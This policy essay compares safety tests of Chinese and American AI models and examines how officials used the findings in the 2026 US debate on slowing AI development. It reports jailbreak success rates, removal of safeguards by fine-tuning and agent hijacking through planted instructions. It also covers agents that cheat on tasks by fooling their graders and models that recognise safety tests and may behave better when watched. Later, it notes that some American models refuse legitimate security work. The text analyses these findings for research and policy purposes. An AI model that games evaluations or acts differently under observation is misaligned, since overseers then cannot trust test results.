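Some American companies also have poor disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the same lower tier as the American companies xAI and Meta, well behind the top three developers. All five had major gaps in their disclosures about risk assessment. By July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. But CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

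Chinese institutes do more testing than these figures suggest, but not all of it helps someone choosing a model. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2025 the academy published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. The academy has found serious risks, but most of its published results don't name the models that had them.

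## Are Chinese and American models compared on equal terms?

Mostly they aren't. The usual comparison is between Chinese models that anyone can download and American services that run behind their developers' filters. This helps a company choose between the two, but it's a poor guide to which developer took more care. The gap in safety results tends to shrink when testers treat the models alike, but it doesn't disappear, though some American models do worse than some Chinese ones.

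### Training, filters and open weights

Suppose one company's model answers 80% of harmful requests under attack and another's answers 10%. The gap may come partly from safety training, if one developer worked harder or more skilfully on refusals, and partly from filters, if the tester left them on for only one model. Publishing a model's weights can also contribute, because users can then remove the refusals.

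These causes usually occur together, since a company that publishes its weights can't make anyone run its filters. But testers can sometimes separate them. DeepSeek hosts its open models behind a filter, so a tester can compare the hosted version with the downloadable one. The developer of a closed model can also give testers access to a version without filters.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get around the safety screening of DNA orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the biology filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. Within two weeks of hearing this from SecureBio, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request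 with the filters off.

A customer would never have noticed the weak version, because the filters blocked the requests anyway. If OpenAI had published those weights, anyone could have used them without the filters, and OpenAI couldn't have replaced every copy.

Some closed models can be retrained too. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers adapt.

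### What CAISI left on and off

For the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus through cloud services. It left their system-level safeguards on, including any filters for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding any filters. All the models still had their refusal training.

CAISI explains in an appendix that it tested the American models as the public gets them and the Chinese models as someone running the weights would get them. It warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service, or through another host, could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

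Comparing Claude with filters to GLM-5.2 without them is right for a bank deciding whether to pay for Claude or run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, because the bank would get Anthropic's filters with Claude but would have to build its own for GLM-5.2. The comparison also helps estimate misuse, because a criminal would choose the copy without filters. It's less useful for a bank that plans to buy GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service.

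The comparison is a seriously flawed way to judge how careful the developers were. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. Z.ai may have trained its model less well, or the American filters may have stopped questions that the models behind them would have answered. SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the second explanation is quite possible.

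CAISI could have run the biology questions on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, which it already had because it used them to measure capability. That would have given a fairly clean comparison of the models' training. CAISI could also have added an American open-weight model, since all four American models in its safeguard tests were closed.

The different settings also make it risky to combine results from the same assessment. CAISI measured the American models' capability with the filters off and their safeguards with the filters on. Each choice makes sense separately, but a reader who combines the results may imagine an American product with the full cyber ability of the unfiltered model and the refusals of the filtered one. The public can't get that product, because the filters that block attackers also block some of the cyber tasks.

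One reply is that a developer who chooses to publish weights knows the filters won't go with them, so Z.ai is responsible for how its bare weights behave. This is reasonable, but the same standard then applies to OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia when they publish weights.

Testers who do vary the filter can still change too many things at once. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 in two setups: on Moonshot's own service with the filter and reasoning mode on, and on another company's service with both off. A difference in the results could come from the filter, the reasoning mode or the host.

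Hosted models also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tested models repeatedly on the same biology prompts over about a month. Most models' scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 stays the same until its owner alters it, so tests of it stay valid for longer.

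### DeepSeek's results with and without its filter

The safety tests in *DeepSeek-R1* are unusually helpful here because DeepSeek gave the same questions to its own models, with and without its "risk control system", and to four models from other companies. DeepSeek says the other companies' results include the effects of any outside filters, but it's unclear whether Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had any.

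| Model | Unsafe answers, plain question | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak | Refusals, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
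| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Under attack, R1 without DeepSeek's filter gave unsafe answers at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than Claude's. With the filter on, its rate was 22 points lower than Claude's. A tester could therefore conclude that R1 is much less safe than Claude or much safer, depending on whether the filter was on.

The missing filter doesn't explain the whole gap. Without filters, R1 was still almost 50 points worse under attack than V3, which is also open and has the same base model. That difference must come mainly from how DeepSeek trained the two models after building the base. V3 was only about 10 points worse than Claude.

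The difference between V3 and R1 shrank to 2 points with the filter on. A good filter can almost completely hide the effects of poor training, so results for filtered products provide little information about the models inside them.

DeepSeek did train R1 for safety. It used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to train a separate model that scored R1's answers. But it added general instructions and preference scoring only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using such scoring for longer could teach R1 to game it. Those 400 steps may have been too few for R1's refusals to withstand jailbreaks.

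Visible reasoning is another source of unfairness. On HarmBench, the bare R1 scored 35% for safety when the grader saw its reasoning and 58% when the reasoning was hidden. Anyone running R1 can read its reasoning, so harmful details there count. But OpenAI didn't show users o1's raw reasoning, so a grader who reads everything R1 writes but only o1's final answer tests R1 more strictly.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. The filtered R1 scored 85.9%, close to Claude's 88.3%, and the bare R1 scored 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the bare model was moderately safe. That seems generous given the scoring. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than the bare R1 did.

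The figures in the table come from a company testing its own filter on questions it wrote, using jailbreaks from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers adapt. According to *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI broke V4-Pro's safeguards in at least 98% of attempts through DeepSeek's official service, so self-hosting can't explain that result. Either the service lacked the kind of filter DeepSeek had described for R1, or the filter didn't stop the attacks.

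### Hartford's objections to the 2025 evaluation

Hartford argued most forcefully that CAISI's 2025 comparison was unfair, calling it a "political hit piece". He discloses that he makes uncensored models such as Dolphin, so he has an interest in persuading people that weak refusals aren't a security problem, but some of his objections are good.

Hartford's main complaint is that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. He names Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and argues that including them would have shown a weakness of open models in general. But the evaluation did include an American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as Ticong reports. Hartford himself calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gives no test results.

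The result for gpt-oss is less clear, because NIST doesn't show whether it was among the models behind the 8% jailbreak figure. If the figure is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. Ticong's range for American models would put it at 12% or less. Either number would be far below DeepSeek's 94%, which would be strong evidence against Hartford's complaint about the security comparison. If gpt-oss took only the performance tests, that complaint stands. It's also unclear whether gpt-oss took the hijacking test.

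Later evidence supports part of his argument. In Reflection AI's biology test, gpt-oss-120b refused far more of the dangerous prompts than any of the eight Chinese models, so an open model can have fairly strong refusals. But weak refusals are common in open models from both countries. Nvidia's open model did poorly in the same test, and Meta's Llama did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test.

Hartford also objects to CAISI's private benchmarks. He's right that outsiders can't check them, and this matters for the hijacking results, which few others have tried to reproduce. Clark's argument for keeping tests private applies here too. The jailbreak finding doesn't depend on trusting CAISI, because DeepSeek and Cisco found much the same about R1 using different questions.

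Hartford is also right about the political purpose. The evaluation carried out a White House plan for winning the AI race, and the commerce secretary used it to promote American products. That could easily have affected which tests CAISI chose and how NIST described them. For example, CAISI measured agreement with Chinese government narratives but, as Hartford points out, didn't look for American bias in American models, so its results can't show which country's models are more biased overall. But a political motive doesn't make a low compliance rate high, and Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak. He attributes this to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which is close to saying that the company took less care.

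His objection about cost is weaker because it misstates CAISI's claim. CAISI compared the cost of finishing a task, but he says it gave no method for claiming that DeepSeek cost more per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge.

Hartford's best point may be the distinction between using DeepSeek's app, running a downloaded copy and using a copy on another company's servers. Prompts typed into the app go to China, while a local copy doesn't send them anywhere by itself. But this distinction doesn't rebut the hijacking results, because a hijacked agent with access to email can send a login code to a stranger from any computer, including its owner's.

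### How much of a national gap can come from open weights

The mix of open and closed models matters when comparing countries. In an invented example, Country A has three closed models and one open model, while Country B has one closed and three open. A tester measures how often the models answer harmful requests.

| | Closed models | Open models | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% (three models) | 60% (one model) | 22.5% |
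| Country B | 15% (one model) | 65% (three models) | 52.5% |

The national averages are 30 points apart. Yet Country B's open models are only 5 points worse than Country A's, and so are its closed ones. The other 25 points appear because Country B has more open models. In general, if open models are worse by the same amount in both countries,

$$G = d + (s_B - s_A)\,e$$

where *G* is the gap between the national averages, *d* is the gap between models of the same type, *s* is the share of a country's models that are open, and *e* is how much worse open models do than closed ones. Here that gives 5 + (0.75 − 0.25) × 50 = 30.

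The real gap may not shrink this much. Its size depends heavily on which American open models the tester picks. Comparing Chinese models with gpt-oss would still show a large gap in biology refusals, while comparing them with Llama would have shown almost none in Cisco's jailbreak test. A serious comparison would include several open models from each country and report them separately from the closed ones.

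### How much American models differ

Even closed American models vary too much for "American" to be a useful category. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four of them under the same conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

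Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers many more models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work, for instance by fooling the system that scores it. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
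|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but that two closed American models were worse. Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a margin of that size is much too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

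Cheating is a different problem from answering dangerous requests, and a model's rank on one test poorly predicts its rank on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against agent hijacking. But on biological misuse, Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Both numbers look low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

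$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

After 50 attempts, this gives 77% for Astra and 96% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the account long before the fiftieth. Still, a comparison isn't on equal terms if one model's figure is for a single attempt and another's is for many.

Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private, as CAISI does with some of its benchmarks. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on more benchmarks. Nvidia didn't obviously benefit from this relationship, since its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition. The hardest to break was another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

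### Models that recognise a test

A comparison under identical conditions may still be unfair if some models are better at detecting that they're being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability weakens safety tests because a model may behave well when it detects a test and badly when it doesn't.

In June 2026, Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, studied whether Chinese models recognize that they are being tested. It used an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

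The models still differed a lot. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports awareness scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

Such differences could distort a comparison. Imagine two models that both misbehave in 2% of the tests they recognise and 20% of the situations they take to be real. The measured rate is

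$$m = a\,b_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,b_{\text{real}}$$

where *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises and each *b* is its rate of bad behaviour. A model that recognises 80% of tests gets a measured rate of 5.6%, and one that recognises 20% gets 16.4%. The second looks about three times worse, although both would misbehave equally often in real use.

If Claude recognises more tests than DeepSeek's models do, its safety results could look better than they should. But awareness scores don't measure how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and the change could also make its results worse. For example, a model that decides a dangerous request is part of a story might answer it more freely.

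The effect probably matters more for tests of how agents behave, such as whether they cheat or resist shutdown, than for simple refusal tests, because a model should refuse an openly malicious request whether or not it suspects a test. The 2025 jailbreak results are also less affected, since DeepSeek's models answered nearly everything and clearly weren't faking good behaviour.

American models don't always show more awareness of being tested. In a July 2026 capability test, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that K3 referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. K3 sometimes reasoned about a grader that didn't exist. LatchBio counted what the models wrote, so it would have missed a model that recognised the test without mentioning it. A low awareness score is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves the same way when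 nobody is testing it.

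## How were the findings used against Chinese models and against American restraint?

American officials and researchers have used the test results mainly to discourage people from using Chinese models. Some of the results, particularly those on agent hijacking, support that advice well. Opposition to an American slowdown has mostly rested on other arguments. In September 2026, Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all argued that America must stay ahead of China, but press reports of their remarks mention no safety test. The evaluations can support an argument against slowing the training of new models, but that argument also needs claims about adoption and Chinese intentions, which safety tests don't measure.

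### Lutnick's statement and the bans on DeepSeek

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broad conclusion from CAISI's first evaluation. In NIST's September 2025 release, he said DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, which says little about foreign AI in general. (France's Mistral makes foreign models too.)

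Lutnick also conflated poor quality with dependence. An easily hijacked agent is an immediate problem for a bank, whoever made the model. But a bank that chose a well-defended Chinese agent might still regret it if Beijing restricted later versions, a risk that hijacking tests don't measure.

Governments had started blocking DeepSeek months before CAISI published anything, so the first bans can't have been based on its results. Data was a major worry, and in 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described DeepSeek's website and app as a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans. The committee recommended barring federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, according to CyberScoop.

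CAISI's evaluation gave supporters of a ban something new to cite. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would bring more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese telecoms company.

Whether a finding supports a ban on official use depends on who suffers from the problem.

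| Finding | Who suffers | Would a ban on official use help? |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends prompts to China | The user | Yes, though a local copy doesn't send them |
| Planted instructions hijack agents | The user | Yes, even with a local copy |
| Answers repeat Party narratives | The user | Yes, for work that touches on Chinese politics |
| The model answers dangerous requests | Other people | Hardly, because an attacker can still download it |
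| Anyone can strip out the refusals | Other people | Hardly, for the same reason |

The 94% jailbreak figure is a weak argument for LaHood's bill. A civil servant who uses DeepSeek to summarise letters isn't going to jailbreak it, and a criminal who wants to jailbreak it doesn't need a government laptop to do so. The hijacking result matters much more, because one of those letters might contain hidden instructions that the model would follow.

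### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, House committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (select committee on the Chinese Communist Party) published a 50-page joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

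The chairmen worried about the strength of Chinese models, whereas Lutnick had presented DeepSeek's weakness as a danger. The foreword, from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, cites NIST's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It also says that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

The chairmen's own example doesn't show much change. They compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which they say was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the two models are comparable, China was about five months behind.

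The report's finding on risks includes an estimate that spending $4,400 to remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This strongly supports CAISI's warning that a refusal score for an open-weight model is only a lower bound on misuse. But it's poor evidence that Z.ai neglected safety training, because the unaltered model refused nearly every request on that test.

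The same technique would probably work on American open-weight models, which the committees want the country to build. An American model could avoid Party narratives and dependence on Beijing, but anyone could still remove its refusals.

Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, a problem that testers would have missed if they never mentioned those topics. The finding is a good reason for caution about using these models to write government software.

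The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is more serious evidence than a test score, but restrictions on American buyers wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who only needed to download the software.

The committees made 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and they propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

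Such a list might help because a bad evaluation can't put off customers who don't know which model they're using. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

The chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Nobody can replace thousands of phone masts that fast. But a model can be harder to find than a mast, because a company can adapt and rename it until nobody outside knows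 where it came from.

The recommendations' headings cover American alternatives, tracing models, defences, penalties for copying American models, and work with allies, but none concerns the pace of American development. Congress was already working on a similar idea in September, when it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

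### An official assessment within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines* (June 2026) asks the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of the system's release. When the paper came out, the department had published three, all of them weeks or months late.

Speed matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a company that adopts one in the first week may have built a product on it by the time CAISI reports on it. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of much of the CNAS report, says the assessments would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

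Three days is enough to run a fixed set of requests with public jailbreaks, but probably not enough for the most informative tests. CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2, and its one-week results on Kimi K3 were preliminary.

A rushed hijacking test would also tend to make a model look more secure than it is, because attacks tailored to that model take time to develop. A 72-hour assessment could work as a first warning if CAISI followed it with a fuller one and nobody treated an early pass as final.

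CNAS could have used CAISI's figures more carefully. In June 2026 it wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The figure was for a 2025 model, and DeepSeek had since released V4.

The ratio is also an odd choice for CNAS's argument because it ranks Chinese models against American ones. The think tank wants policymakers to judge Chinese AI by what it can do, since such rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. The hijacking rates themselves would have suited its argument better.

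The Chinese editors who introduced the translation dismissed the security threats described in the report as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. Chinese testers also found DeepSeek's refusals easy to break, so the editors' criticism may be fair as a comment on motives but doesn't refute the test results.

CNAS comes fairly close to using an evaluation against American restraint. It complains that research and regulation have focused almost entirely on American developers, exaggerating their risks and giving Chinese developers "a free pass". But it doesn't argue against a slowdown, and all six of its recommendations are about monitoring Chinese AI.

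### What Trump, Johnson and Bessent said

The argument over a slowdown intensified sharply on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed.

Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but said America was leading China and "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By 26 September he was blunter, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and comparing the warnings to hoaxes, as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports.

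Johnson also wanted some guardrails. On 15 September he rejected a moratorium, saying America would "lose our edge to China", but added that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

These two positions are hard to reconcile. If all the leading American companies agreed to slow down, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered the slowdown. Johnson could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown as soon as they start to lose their lead, while a law takes time to repeal. That's a reasonable objection to a badly designed moratorium, but by making it he would accept that American companies can slow down somewhat without losing their lead.

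At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, Bessent said that no other issue would count if China were to "pull away from us on AI" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later he told Congress that Chinese companies were copying closed American models and that America needed more open-source AI of its own (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

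Bessent did give safety some weight, though. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for AI companies. In November he described a new dialogue with Beijing in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

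All three men were therefore arguing against slower development while accepting some other form of restraint. None of their reported remarks relies on Chinese models being unsafe. CAISI's refusal scores don't affect an argument about who wins, because that argument would be just as strong if DeepSeek had the best safeguards in the world.

Chinese commentators took these arguments as evidence of anxiety about China. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that efforts to contain China were pushing safety and long-term risks aside (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of the companies calling for a slowdown, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Both articles come from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with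 its own reasons to present American safety concerns as protectionism.

### An argument that does use the evaluations

Someone who wanted to use the test results against American restraint would need three premises:

1. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones.
2. If American developers hold back, users or the technical lead will move to Chinese models.
3. That move would do more harm than the restraint prevents.

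The evaluations provide direct evidence only for the first premise. It's true of DeepSeek and of many other Chinese models, particularly on biology questions, but GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2 did well on some tests, and some leading American models did badly.

The third premise depends on how large the difference is and how many people switch. Suppose each use of a Chinese model carries *k* times the risk of an American one. Restraint cuts the risk from American models by a fraction *r*, but makes a share *s* of their users switch to Chinese models. Total risk falls only if

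$$s < \frac{r}{k - 1 + r}$$

If Chinese models are three times as risky as American ones and restraint cuts American risk by 30%, restraint raises total risk once more than 13% of users switch to Chinese models. If Chinese models are twelve times as risky, that threshold falls below 3%. These numbers are invented, and the "12 times" from CAISI's hijacking test measures only one kind of risk. But the argument deserves a proper answer, because with a large enough gap in safety, a small loss of users could cancel out the benefit of an American safety measure.

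### Do safety rules or prices drive adoption?

The second premise is that restraint sends users to China. The growth of Chinese models so far doesn't fit this premise well. NIST reported that DeepSeek downloads rose nearly 1,000% in the first nine months of 2025, when America had no pause, so an American slowdown can't have caused the rise.

The House committees also attributed the use of Chinese models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

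Airbnb, a typical customer, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

*US advisory says China’s open-source AI threatens US lead*, in China Economic Review, reports that a congressional advisory body also attributed the popularity of Chinese models to their low prices. CNAS put those prices at up to 17 times lower than those of comparable American models, according to the Huxiu translation. Technology executives such as Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase have publicly recommended Chinese models as a way to save money, according to a CNBC story on Slashdot.

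Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose in 2025 even though CAISI found a comparable American model cheaper to use, so price can't fully explain their popularity. Many of these users presumably wanted a model they could alter and run themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss also allowed this, and it had far more downloads in its first month than Kimi K2 Thinking did. American developers can evidently attract such users when they release a good model of this kind.

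Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in support of the House report. Montgomery thinks companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. If he's right, poor test results won't do much to deter American companies from using Chinese models, and American safety measures won't drive many customers away unless they raise prices or make American models less useful.

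Some safety measures make models less useful. Techstrong.it, in its account of the advisory body's findings, reports that American companies offer their best models only through their own services, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. A customer that needs to run a model on its own machines can't use those models and may choose a Chinese one instead. It's hard to tell how much of this restriction is due to safety, because these companies also make their money by selling access.

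Refusals by American models can also drive users to Chinese ones, and the clearest case is cyber defense. In July 2026 a congressional aide said the House committees wanted to ensure that companies and cyber defenders didn't have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. If an American model refuses to produce a working exploit that a defender needs, the defender has a good reason to switch to GLM-5.2, which never refused such work in CAISI's test. Developers can reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

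Airbnb can answer questions about check-in times without a model that can attack a network or design a virus. American companies could publish cheap, customisable models for this kind of work and still be careful with their most dangerous ones. Bessent and the House committees want more American open models, but that goal doesn't require the country to train frontier models faster.

### Would the world be less safe?

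Even if ordinary users do switch, most of them don't become more dangerous, though the formula above treats everyone alike. For example, a guest who wants the wifi password poses no more threat when Airbnb changes its model. Few people want help with an attack, and those who do can already download a Chinese model whether or not American companies slow down.

Ordinary users who switch to a Chinese model face other risks, since their agents may be easier to hijack and the answers may contain more Chinese Communist Party narratives. The hijacking results vary widely between Chinese models, so that risk depends on which one people choose.

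The argument is much stronger when it concerns the technical lead. American developers have usually reached dangerous abilities first, which gives defenders time to prepare. If a Chinese developer reached one first and published the model's weights, everyone would have it at once.

This assumes that China would keep publishing its best models after taking the lead, which it might not do. A company that is behind can win users by giving its models away, but a leader has more to gain by selling access. The House foreword notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

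If China did close its best models, outsiders would find them harder to misuse, and the bigger worry would be how the Chinese state used them. The House committees found a July tender for a military cyber training facility that required the use of DeepSeek, according to IANS. Refusal tests are almost useless for judging this danger, because a government can use a version without refusals. American officials may be right to fear it, but they can't support that fear with CAISI's compliance rates.

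### Which kinds of restraint does the argument reach?

The argument that American models should win because they have better safeguards is self-defeating when used to justify fewer refusals. If American developers weakened their safeguards to compete, their models would no longer have that advantage, and it would matter less for safety which country's models people used. The argument can still support fixing clumsy refusals, such as those that block legitimate security work.

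Testing a model before release shortens the lead only slightly, because the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. A delay of a few weeks would matter only if a rival were about that far behind.

The argument is strongest against slowing the training of more capable models. If China kept its pace, a six-month American pause would reduce the 8-month lead that CAISI estimated over DeepSeek V4 Pro to about two months. In cyber skills, where UK AISI estimated a lead of 4 to 7 months, the same pause could eliminate the lead, while a one-month pause would leave most of that lead intact. The effect therefore depends heavily on the length of the pause, which politicians who rejected "brakes" or "a moratorium" in September didn't discuss.

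### How can China be far behind if America can't afford to pause?

On 26 September, Trump said that America was "leading China by a lot" and gave this as a reason not to slow down. But a large lead would give America room for caution, so if America has no such room, the lead can't be very large.

Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is similarly hard to reconcile with opposing a pause, though he made it a year earlier and about only one company. The House chairmen avoid this problem by saying the gap has narrowed.

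The best reply is that a lead can be large in capability but short in time. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were 14 times V4 Pro's, which amounts to a lag of about 8 months. The gap looks tiny on other measures. Qi's article cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in overall performance. The lead in months is the useful number for a decision about a pause, and 8 months is a short time in which to regain a lost position.

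Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute combined both parts of this reply in testimony to the House select committee. He called China a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceed its abilities because it is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors (Mahmood, 2026). Such a country can be clearly behind and still catch up quickly with a rival that stops.

Another reply is that small leads may grow. If AI systems increasingly do AI research, whoever is ahead when progress speeds up might gain a permanent lead, which seems to be roughly what Bessent feared. Even a brief pause at the wrong moment could then have serious consequences. This is probably the best argument against slowing down, but it depends on a forecast about AI research, and whether DeepSeek refuses to write malware is not evidence for or against that forecast.

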